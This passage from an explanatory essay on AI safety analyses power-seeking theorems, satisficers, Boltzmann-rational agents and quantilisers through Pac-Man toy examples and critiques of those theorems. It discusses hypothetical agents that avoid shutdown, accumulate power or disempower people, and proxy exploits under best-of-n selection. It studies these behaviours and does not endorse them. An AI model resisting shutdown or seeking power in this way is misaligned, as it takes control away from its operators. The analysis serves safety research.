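- quantilising, for any fraction q, provided that the base distribution is uniform

The proof does not cover a quantiliser that draws from human behaviour, whose base distribution is far from uniform.

For every rule except quantilising, the proposition also applies when the agent's objective is uncertain. We can start with a probability distribution over utility functions and reassign the outcomes in all of them at once. The vote then compares the average probabilities of choosing A and choosing B.

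All seven rules choose using only the expected utilities of an option and its alternatives, regardless of what the option is called or what it involves. Turner and Tadepalli call such rules EU-determined, and Theorem A.13 extends the result to every such rule that gives a probability of choosing from each set. It therefore also covers unusual agents, such as one that always picks the option with expected utility closest to 5. In the Pac-Man orbit, that agent dies when death is worth 5, so it too survives in four of the six variants.

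The proof starts from the fact that if we swap two outcomes both in a lottery and in the utility function, the lottery's expected utility does not change. The same numbers are still multiplied together, only in a different order. Since the rule uses nothing but expected utilities, and the menu as a whole stays the same, it must treat Bᵢ after the swap exactly as it treated A before:

p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u).

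As φᵢ undoes itself, the same reasoning gives p(A | φᵢ·u) = p(Bᵢ | u). Now suppose that the agent favours A under u. Then

p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢ·u).

Both "≥" signs hold because Bᵢ is part of B, so the agent is at least as likely to choose from B as from Bᵢ. The ">" sign holds because we assumed that the agent favours A. Comparing the two ends of the line shows that the agent favours B after the swap, which is condition 1 for retargetability. Condition 2 holds because any assignment of numbers to outcomes is a valid utility function.

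For condition 3, suppose that φᵢ·u and φⱼ·v were the same utility function, although i and j differ and both u and v favour A. Swap number j leaves Bᵢ alone, so Bᵢ is as probable under φⱼ·v as it is under v. This gives

p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(Bᵢ | φⱼ·v) = p(Bᵢ | v) ≤ p(B | v) < p(A | v).

But exchanging the roles of u and v gives p(A | v) < p(A | u), which is a contradiction. So the swaps never overlap, and the result follows from Theorem 3.6.

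This argument doesn't require the agent to prefer high expected utility to low. Adding randomness, lowering the threshold or raising the temperature doesn't change it either. The theorem applies unless the menu lacks the necessary copies or something other than expected utility influences the agent's choice.

### Why mixing rules doesn't help

Combining several soft rules does not necessarily remove the tendency to seek power. Suppose an agent flips a coin and acts as a Boltzmann-rational agent with T = 1 on heads and as a satisficer with t = 3 on tails. Each outcome's probability is then the average of its probabilities under the two rules. Pac-Man dies with probability 0.747 when death is worth 10, 0.253 when it is worth 5 and about 0.00002 when it is worth 0. Of the six ways to assign these values to the three outcomes, four make survival more likely than death and two make death more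 likely.

The mixture still tends to seek power because both of the rules it combines depend only on expected utilities, and so does their average. The same applies if the agent chooses its threshold at random, or uses a different temperature every day, as long as that choice depends on nothing about the options except their expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general lemma that covers any formula for combining rules whose output never decreases when one of its inputs increases, such as multiplying two rules' probabilities and adding those of a third.

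Even a coin flip between the maximiser and the minimiser doesn't produce an agent that favours death. The maximiser chooses death only when it is worth 10, and the minimiser only when it is worth 0. The mixture therefore chooses death with probability one half in four variants and zero in the other two.

### The average doesn't change

The vote records which option each variant favours, but not by how much. The calculation below gives how often Pac-Man dies on average if all six variants are equally likely. It is based on the symmetry just described and is not one of Turner and Tadepalli's theorems.

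Take any of the four rules in the Pac-Man table, and add up the probability of death over the six variants. Do the same for the cherry and for the apple. The three totals must be equal, because the rule ignores the outcomes' names, and exchanging any two names turns the list of six variants into the same list in a different order. Within each variant the three probabilities add up to 1, so the three totals add up to 6. Each total is therefore 2, and the average probability of death is

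2/6 = 1/3.

This is exact for all four rules. The next table separates the variants by the utility of death and includes some other rules. The figures for best of 2 and the quantiliser follow from their formulas.

| Decision rule | P(death) if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1/3 |
| Minimiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1/3 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1/3 |
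| Boltzmann, T = 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1/3 |
| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1/3 |
| Boltzmann, T = 100 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 1/3 |
| Satisficer, t = 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1/3 |
| Best of 2 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 1/3 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5, uniform base | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 1/3 |
| Random choice of ending | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1/3 |

The utility function completely determines what a maximiser chooses, but it has less influence under a softer rule. As the temperature of the Boltzmann-rational agent rises, the three columns move closer together until the utility function hardly matters. The average stays the same throughout, because any reduction in the risk of survival-seeking under some variants comes with an equal increase under others.

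Softness can make an agent less likely to accept shutdown when its designers want it to. Suppose that Pac-Man's death stands for shutdown and that the designers have given death the highest utility. The maximiser always goes left into the ghost, but the satisficer does so only half the time. As the Boltzmann-rational agent's temperature rises without limit, its probability of survival approaches 2/3. If death has the lowest utility instead, the maximiser never accepts it, while the Boltzmann-rational agent at very high temperature does so about a third of the time.

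The vote gives a different picture of the same change. The Boltzmann-rational agent favours survival under a utility function that ranks death first once

e^(10/T) < e^(5/T) + 1,

which happens at temperatures above about 10.4. The vote then goes from 4 to 2 in favour of survival to 6 to 0. By this measure the softer agent has a stronger tendency to seek power, although it survives exactly as often on average. So it would be a mistake to read the size of the majority as the size of the risk.

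With a larger menu, softness can override the objective altogether. Imagine a version of the game with 1,000 endings, only one of which is death. If every ending is available with certainty and an EU-determined rule always picks one, the average probability of death over any orbit is 1/1,000. Now suppose death is worth 10 and all 999 other endings are worth 0. The Boltzmann-rational agent with T = 1 chooses death with probability

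e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 0.957.

With T = 2, the probability that the agent chooses death falls to 0.129, so it stays alive 87% of the time even though death is the only ending it values. Each of the 999 other endings is very unlikely, but their probabilities add up. Whether a temperature is low enough for the objective to control the agent depends on how many options the agent has, so a temperature that worked in tests with few options might not work with many.

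The calculation assumes that swaps can turn any option into any other without changing the menu, which is not true of the menu with gambles. It also assumes that the rule always chooses something, but the satisficer with a threshold of 11 sometimes chooses nothing.

### Where Turner places the danger

Turner concludes that agents based on expected utility are dangerous mainly because a change in their objective redirects them so easily, rather than because they maximise. This also makes them easy to get wrong. Suppose a set of outcomes B contains n copies of another set A, where n is large, and most outcomes in B are bad. For every utility function that keeps the agent in A, there are n variants that lead it into B. Replacing the maximiser with a satisficer doesn't remove those variants.

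Retargetability also makes an agent useful, because people want a system that can clean a room today and do something else tomorrow when they change its objective. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable for this reason. DQN, an early algorithm, never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and changing the rewards for the game's items doesn't get it out. An algorithm that explored enough would stay at the starting position if that were the only thing rewarded, and would learn to finish the game if the reward moved to the ending.

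They prove a version of this for a simple learner with five actions, each with a fixed reward. In each of 100 trials, it usually takes the action that has looked best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the others at random. After the trials, it keeps the action with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% if ε = 0.2. The learner therefore nearly always ends up with the best action, and swapping that action's reward with another's nearly always switches its choice to the other action. If one action is in A and the other four are in B, the learner is 4-fold retargetable, even though it is never given the actions' expected utilities.

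However, redirection doesn't fully explain these results. The agent that picks an ending at random ignores its objective, so nobody can redirect it by changing that objective, but it still survives two thirds of the time. It tends to survive only because most endings require survival. With a maximiser, the number of such endings matters only to someone who doesn't know its utility function. Designers who could specify exactly the right utility function would have reason to prefer the maximiser, since it would reliably do what they wanted.

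Turner's conclusion is therefore most worrying if designers often get the objective wrong and their mistakes are spread fairly evenly over an orbit. Turner and colleagues note that some variants may be more likely than others in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes limits on using such results to predict what future agents will do.

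## How much does the power-seeking result show about real agents?

The theorem applies to agents that choose by expected utility alone from a set of outcomes with the right symmetries. Its result is a count of variants of a utility function, and "power" means only having a wide choice of outcomes. Real agents may differ from this description, but some differences matter much more than others.

### Pressing buttons and choosing destinations

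The theorem implies that even an agent that chooses at random tends to survive in Pac-Man. Turner argues that this agent picks an ending at random and then navigates there competently, and most endings lie beyond the first ghost. An agent that presses buttons at random is different, because it bumps into walls until a ghost soon catches it, and random behaviour of this kind usually isn't dangerous.

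Choosing moves at random can give very different results from choosing an ending at random. Suppose Pac-Man must pass ten junctions to get out of danger, and at each one only one of the four directions is safe and the others are fatal. If he moves at random, he gets through with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If 999 of the game's 1,000 endings lie past the last junction, an agent that picks an ending at random and knows how to reach it gets through 99.9% of the time.

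Turner and Tadepalli give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the prediction reverses depending on whether rewards attach to buttons or to later outcomes. The player has five buttons: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the agent will die unless it first presses "down". If rewards attach to the buttons, four variants of the rewards favour another button for each one that favours "down", so most variants lead to death. If rewards attach to later outcomes, most variants favour staying alive, so the agent presses "down". Turner and Tadepalli are less worried by an agent that people can redirect only between buttons, but they also consider it less useful.

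The effect of a soft rule therefore depends on which choice it softens. If Pac-Man takes the right turn 90% of the time at each of the ten junctions, he gets through the maze only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. This makes him less likely to gain power, but also less likely to finish any useful task beyond the maze. An agent that uses the soft rule only to choose its destination, and then travels there skilfully, doesn't have this handicap.

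### Searching from "do nothing"

Turner and Tadepalli cite Herbert Simon for satisficing, but their satisficing result covers only an agent that picks uniformly at random from the acceptable options, not Simon's agent, which stops at the first acceptable option it finds.

Suppose a ghost catches Pac-Man if he does nothing. He considers the endings from least to most effort, starting with death, then the cherry, then the apple, and accepts the first one with a utility of at least 3. The table shows his probability of surviving under this rule, under the uniform draw, and under the same rule with the order reversed.

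| Cherry | Apple | Death | Uniform draw | Search from "do nothing" | Search from the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With the uniform draw, two variants favour survival and none favours death. If the search starts from "do nothing", four variants favour death and two favour survival. If it starts from the apple, six favour survival and none favours death.

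The ordered search breaks the symmetry because swapping the utilities no longer changes which option the agent chooses. Suppose death is worth 10 and the cherry 5. After a swap, a maximiser chooses the cherry, but the ordered searcher still chooses death, because it checks death first and 5 is good enough. Its choice depends on the search order as well as on expected utility, so it is not EU-determined.

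The effect grows with the number of possible endings. Suppose there are 1,000 endings, one of which is shutdown, and half of them reach the threshold under each utility function in an orbit. A search that starts with shutdown accepts it under half of these functions, while the uniform draw picks it with an average probability of 1/1,000.

A satisficer that starts its search from "do nothing" can escape the theorem, but only if its threshold is low. With a threshold of 8 in the three-ending game, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so the agent chooses exactly as a maximiser would, whatever the search order. The designers must also make sure that the search starts from "do nothing", because an agent that learns its own search order might start anywhere.

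### Objectives that nobody would choose

The power-seeking result gives every variant in an orbit the same weight, but designers don't choose objectives at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the objectives that designers actually choose. Rearranging a reward function shows, at most, that they should use some judgement in choosing one.

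The philosopher Thorstad develops the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with an example about himself. He can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. If he can also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and 18 of them rank a crime first. The proportion that favours crime has risen from a half to three quarters, but Thorstad is hardly any more likely to commit one.

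The theorem is about a set of agents, one for each variant of a utility function, but a real agent has only one utility function. A maximiser that values death most will always choose death, no matter how many other variants would lead an agent to survive.

This objection is weaker against a satisficer that chooses at random, with equal probability, among the acceptable options. With Thorstad's values and a threshold of −200, it would find helping, robbing and blackmailing all acceptable, so it would commit a crime two thirds of the time even though it ranks helping first. If we added ten more crimes that reach the threshold, that share would rise to 12/13, or about 92%. A maximiser with good values would still help, however many bad options we added. Raising the threshold to 0 would solve the problem here, since helping is the only option that scores above 0.

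The best defence of equal weights is that if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another to receive a high utility. Christian Tarsney makes this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He also argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anywhere near random.

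A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose designers want an agent to shut down, and they give it the right objective 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it gets a random variant from an orbit with 1,000 endings, one of which is shutdown. A maximiser then refuses to shut down with probability

0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999, or just under 1%.

With a million endings instead of a thousand, the figure would still be just under 1%. Nearly all of the risk depends on how often the designers make mistakes, and the theorem gives no estimate of that. However, Turner thinks relying on designers to know which objectives are safe would be risky, because an objective's effects are hard to foresee.

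### Inexact copies

Turner and colleagues observe that the symmetries they need arise automatically in many environments where the agent can die or be shut down. Exact copies of a whole set of options are harder to find. If the apple is even slightly harder to reach than the cherry, swapping the two changes the set of options, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Turner accepts that the symmetries often don't hold exactly, but doubts that they need to. He asks whether agents would stop tending to stay alive if we added some irregular randomness to their environment.

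We can test this on the earlier menu, where Pac-Man chooses between certain death and two gambles on the fruits. Suppose each gamble gives its likelier fruit with probability p instead of 60%, and death and the two fruits have utilities of 10, 8 and 0 in some order. Then p affects a maximiser's choice between death and survival only when death is worth 8. In that case the better gamble is worth 10p, so the maximiser survives only if p is above 0.8.

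With p = 0.99, Pac-Man survives in four of the six variants instead of two, just as he would if he could choose either fruit for certain. Turner is therefore right about small departures from symmetry in this orbit. But the theorem's guarantee, which covers every orbit, no longer holds. If the utilities are 10, 9.95 and 0, even p = 0.99 is too low, and Pac-Man dies in four of the six variants.

The gambles also illustrate a conflict that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in a different way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. He finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, protect its present desires, and prefer acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, though preferring more choices may lead to either in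 a particular case.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explains that the biases can conflict. More contingency plans begin with an act that leads to many later choices, but such an act may also leave more to chance. He does not know which effect is stronger in general. On Pac-Man's menu, survival offers more choices but also leaves more to chance, and which matters more depends on p.

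Another problem is that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland, by the same reasoning that applied to survival.

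If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to keep them out of trouble. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dreams are much alike and value them about equally, it is unclear why the number of states mattered. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second answer.

Dreamland is a good reason not to treat the number of states as evidence about behaviour. A paperclip-making agent has no use for a million different dreams in which nobody makes a paperclip. The relevant count is the number of outcomes that its objective values differently, and we can't work that out without knowing something about the objectives that agents are likely to have.

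### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Even an agent that reliably kept its options open might not threaten anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
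3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

The second claim may not follow from the first, because an agent can have reasons not to pursue something useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since it would take a long time and he would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has a reason not to gather resources, because that would delay the delivery. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

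The step to the third claim is larger still. Most people want a salary, but very few try to rule the world.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem goes beyond Goal Realization because it concerns what agents choose, not only what would be useful to them. But the agents in it only choose from larger sets of outcomes, and nobody has to lose anything when they do. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

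Tarsney gives an example in which power is not rivalrous, meaning that one person can have it without reducing anyone else's. Some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that the group will accept any toppings anyone suggests, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. Shutdown is such a case, because an agent that makes sure nobody can switch it off takes that ability away from its operators.

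It can also be unclear which of two options gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. His proof uses two options, which look like this when there are ten possible outcomes:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/9.
- The agent can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/12.

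An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The first option rules out the bad outcome, so it gives this agent an expected utility of 1, while the agent can get only 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/9 from the first option and 1/4 from the second. We can't say which option "power-seeking" agents will take without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

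This matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any maximiser would find that attractive, unless its alternatives were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. In a world of many competing agents, where none can expect that much control, Tarsney thinks the general tendency may be little help in predicting what a particular agent will do.

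The power-seeking result assumes that agents maximise, but part of the reasoning also applies to agents with softer decision rules. Near-absolute power lets an agent get close to the best possible outcome, so a plan that secures such power without giving up much else will pass almost any threshold the agent could meet.

An agent that disliked power-seeking in itself could have a reason to reject the plan, and Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. That reply is weaker when designers have trained an agent to dislike power, because they then have some evidence about its preferences, though the training may have failed.

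### Agents that learn

A trained agent discovers only some of the possible outcomes during training. In one of Turner's examples, an agent has a trillion actions, only two of which lead to a particular outcome. If it tries 100 actions at random, its chance of finding that outcome is about one in five billion. A reward for the outcome therefore almost never affects what the agent learns, and the symmetry fails. With enough training, the agent would find the outcome and the theorem would apply again.

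Turner and Tadepalli apply the same idea to agents at three levels of skill in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They suppose that an agent's reward depends on which keys, swords, torches or amulets it holds at the end. DQN, the least skilled of the three, never gets out of the first room, whatever the items are worth.

A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. In the first room, the agent can get only a key. If it stays there because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. (An ideal learner would leave either way, since it could get both.) Go-Explore, a later algorithm that handles rare rewards well and remembers how to return to promising places, can probably explore far more of the level, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even easier to redirect.

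"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" presents the wider claim, that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, as speculation. The claim is plausible because an agent can't pursue outcomes it never learns to reach. Researchers can test it by training agents on many different reward functions and recording how their behaviour changes. But skill only removes an obstacle to power-seeking, and whether a skilled agent seeks power still depends on its goal.

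Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind try to take that goal into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both "get the coin" and "get to the end". If the coin is somewhere else after training, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

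Krakovna and Kramár then place the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping them always gives another training-compatible goal. Suppose the agent prefers to shut down. We can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other many times, so after the swap it prefers to carry on.

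This works only if the agent cares enough about the future. Suppose it reaches the repeatable state on its third step and returns every third step after that, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Compared with a single reward on the first step, all these visits together count for

γ² + γ⁵ + γ⁸ + … = γ²/(1 − γ³).

The proof requires a total above 1. If γ = 0.9, the total is about 3, so the swap is certain to change the agent's choice. If γ = 0.5, the total is about 0.29, and the agent may still prefer to shut down. If the total is above 1 for n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99% when there are 99 such states.

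This answers the complaint about designers better than the original theorem does, because the goals now have to fit what the designers rewarded. But Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal, that it picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that no reward is negative, and that nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training. Their agent is also optimal for the goal it learns, so the result doesn't cover a satisficer.

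The random pick is the most doubtful assumption, and Turner later criticised arguments that rely on counting in this way. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) repeats the example of a neural network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and the network trained on only 992 of them. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked a function at random, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. So we can't predict what a network will learn just by counting the functions that fit its training data.

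Turner also came to reject optimal policies as a starting point. When a critic said in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, Turner disagreed, but later added that the critic had been "very right" and that failing to listen had been a serious error. In the 2024 essay, Turner explains that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained network does not necessarily try to obtain reward, so the best possible policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to what training produces.

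The essay blames this confusion for the thousands of hours Turner spent proving power-seeking theorems. Turner jokes about being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". Of the two resulting papers, Turner has been kinder to the later one, written with Tadepalli, because it doesn't assume optimality and has some chance of applying to realistic agents. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. For such agents, it matters whether they maximise, satisfice or choose in some other way.

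### What survives

The claim that softness alone removes the tendency to seek power applies to every soft agent, so one counterexample refutes it. The three-ending Pac-Man game provides several, and they refute the claim regardless of any doubts about real training, designers or environments.

A satisficer would be dangerous only if it chose among far-reaching outcomes, if it was skilled enough to bring them about, and if many of the outcomes that reached its threshold were harmful to people. The theorem establishes none of these conditions, so it doesn't show that soft agents are dangerous. But anyone who proposes such an agent as safe has to name something besides its softness that steers it away from seeking power, as the search from "do nothing" does for Pac-Man.

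## Does it help to choose only among ordinary behaviours?

We can steer a soft agent away from power by starting its search from "do nothing" or by tying its choices to what people ordinarily do. A quantiliser whose base distribution is human behaviour can only do things that people might do, and it can't do any of them much more often than people would. Jessica Taylor proved in a few lines how much protection this gives.

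### The bound

Let D(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantiliser. Plans wholly inside the top fraction get exactly D(x)/q, and the others get no more than that. So for every plan,

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be some harm that plan x does and that the proxy leaves out. The only assumption is that c(x) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

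Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(x) · c(x).

The quantiliser's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. That is at most 10 times as high with q = 0.1, and at most 100 times with q = 0.01. The bound holds for every non-negative measure of harm, so we can apply it without knowing what the harm is.

On the fundraising menu, people run the national campaign 1% of the time, so its hidden £12,000 loan costs them £120 on average. The quantiliser with q = 0.5 runs it 2% of the time and loses £240 on average. If the sponsored run has the hidden cost instead, people lose £3,600 on average and the quantiliser loses £7,200. The quantiliser doubles the average loss in both cases, but people's loss was already large in the second.

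### Why no other rule does better

If designers insist on this guarantee for some fixed q and otherwise want the highest possible score, the quantiliser is the best rule they can choose.

To see why, imagine an adversary who decides where the hidden costs lie after seeing the agent's rule. If the rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution D, the adversary puts all the cost on that plan, and the rule breaks the guarantee. On the fundraising menu, the maximiser runs the campaign 100 times as often as people do, the Boltzmann-rational agent 64 times and the satisficer 33 times. A rule is safe against every such adversary only if it gives each plan x a probability of at most D(x)/q.

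With q = 0.5, the limits for the five plans, from the campaign down to the collection tins, are 2%, 18%, 60%, 80% and 40%. To get the highest average score, we give the best plan as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 100%. The first three plans use up 80%, so the cake stalls get the remaining 20%, as they do under the quantiliser.

A rule that takes an action with zero base probability has no guarantee, because the base distribution doesn't limit how harmful that action can be. Carey points out that this affects agents that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to humans. If actions vary continuously, like the force on a robot's joint, any exact action has a base probability of zero.

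### A limit on power-seeking

The same limit applies to any group of actions, because we can add up the inequalities for its members. If people would take a power-seeking action once in a million choices, a quantiliser with q = 1% takes one with probability at most

(1/1,000,000) × 100 = 1/10,000.

It reaches this limit only if all the power-seeking actions rank in the top 1%. If they all rank lower, it never takes them. Building a maximiser and handing it the task is also an action, so the limit covers that too if people hardly ever do it.

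This limit holds for every utility function, whereas the power-seeking theorem is about most variants of a utility function. In the three-ending Pac-Man game, suppose Pac-Man dies 98% of the time under the base distribution and gets each fruit 1% of the time. The table compares this base distribution with a uniform one, using q = 0.5 for both. Each row covers two of the six variants.

| Utility of death | Survival, uniform base | Survival, base that dies 98% of the time |
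|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 4% |

With the uniform base, four of the six variants favour survival and two favour death. With the other base, all six favour death, even though the rule and the value of q are the same.

This doesn't contradict Turner and Tadepalli, whose result covers quantilisers only when the base distribution is uniform. Here, death has a base probability of 98% and the cherry 1%, so swapping their utilities does not swap the agent's choices.

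The protection therefore comes from the base distribution. Quantilising weakens it in return for a higher score, making any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base. A bad base can also make things worse. If the base survives 98% of the time, the quantiliser with q = 0.5 survives at least 96% of the time, even when its utility function ranks death first. People rarely choose to die, so designers who want an agent to accept shutdown should be cautious about modelling it on them.

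### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit if the draws come from ordinary behaviour rather than from a uniform list. A language model can write n answers to a question, for example, and a second model, the reward model, can score them so that the system returns the best. The system can't return a harmful answer unless at least one of the n draws is harmful. If each draw is harmful with probability p, then

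P(harmful answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n · p.

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, the chance that the method picks it is again at most about 1 in 10,000 with 100 draws, and at most 63% with a million. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the method's ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

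Best-of-100 and the 1% quantiliser both make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantiliser's choice ranks slightly higher on average, as we should expect from Taylor's optimality result. If there are no ties, it outranks an average of 99.5% of the base distribution, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

The benefit also grows much more slowly with the number of draws than the limit on harm does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers draws whose true values follow a normal distribution. Even a perfect judge who picks the best of n draws gains at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations over an average draw. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises this maximum gain from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, but makes the limit on a rare harmful action 100 times looser.

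With an imperfect judge, extra draws can do harm while the scores still look good. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the best of n draws scores at least as well as a fresh draw n/(n + 1) of the time, but its shortfall in true reward can grow roughly in proportion to √n. Going from 4 draws to 100 raises that share from 80% to 99% and can make the shortfall about five times as large.

### When useful actions are rare

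A limit of 1 in 10,000 on power-seeking is useful only if the top 1% of ordinary behaviour is good enough for the task. If only one ordinary action in a thousand achieves anything useful, a 1% quantiliser does something useless at least 90% of the time. Lowering q to 0.1% to fix this raises the limit to 1 in 1,000.

The designers might instead keep q at 1% and discard the useless actions before ranking the rest, but this is worse because it can remove most of the protection. If the power-seeking actions all count as useful, their share rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the 1% quantiliser may take one up to 10% of the time. The designers need a base distribution that is safe even among useful actions.

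For a task that people can hardly ever do, the limit on the probability of harm may disappear. If one human plan in a billion would cure cancer, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion. Then 1/q times one in a million is about 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The risk then depends on how common harmful solutions are compared with harmless ones. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. Few people would propose this, so a quantiliser is unlikely to do it as long as real cures are much more common. But if both are equally rare, an agent that draws only from plans that lower cancer rates will pick the harmful one half the time.

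*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, is sceptical of limited optimisation for a related reason. It says the idea is based on the intuition that exploits take more optimisation pressure to find than the desired behaviour does. But the limit also restricts planning unrelated to exploits, so the survey expects it to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That judgement seems right for tasks at the edge of human ability, but less obviously so for tasks that people already do well.

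### Harm that is already in the base

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if we can't be sure about any particular apple. But it also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

Human behaviour is not obviously a safe base distribution, because people seek money, promotion and influence all the time. If 5% of human plans for some task involve gathering more resources than it needs, a 1% quantiliser may do so every time, since it can make such plans up to 100 times as likely. This limit only constrains actions whose probability in the base distribution is below q, which is 1% here.

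The "at most 1/q times worse" bound is also of little use when a single failure can be arbitrarily bad. If we treat the permanent loss of human control as infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite for both the quantiliser and the people whose behaviour it samples from, so the bound is uninformative. The limit on probability still holds, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster is hardly acceptable, and an agent makes many choices.

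The bound assumes that unforeseen effects are never beneficial, so it can fail when some are. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 100 units of unforeseen harm. People choose from both halves, so the effects cancel out on average. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and does 100 units of harm every time. MIRI reports Taylor's warning that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

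### Too much or too little

A quantiliser with a good base distribution can still fail if q is wrong. Suppose 90% of ordinary plans are mediocre and score 2, and 9.9% are good and score 8. The other 0.1% are exploits, which score 10 but do 100 units of hidden harm, so their true value is −90.

| q | Exploits chosen | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
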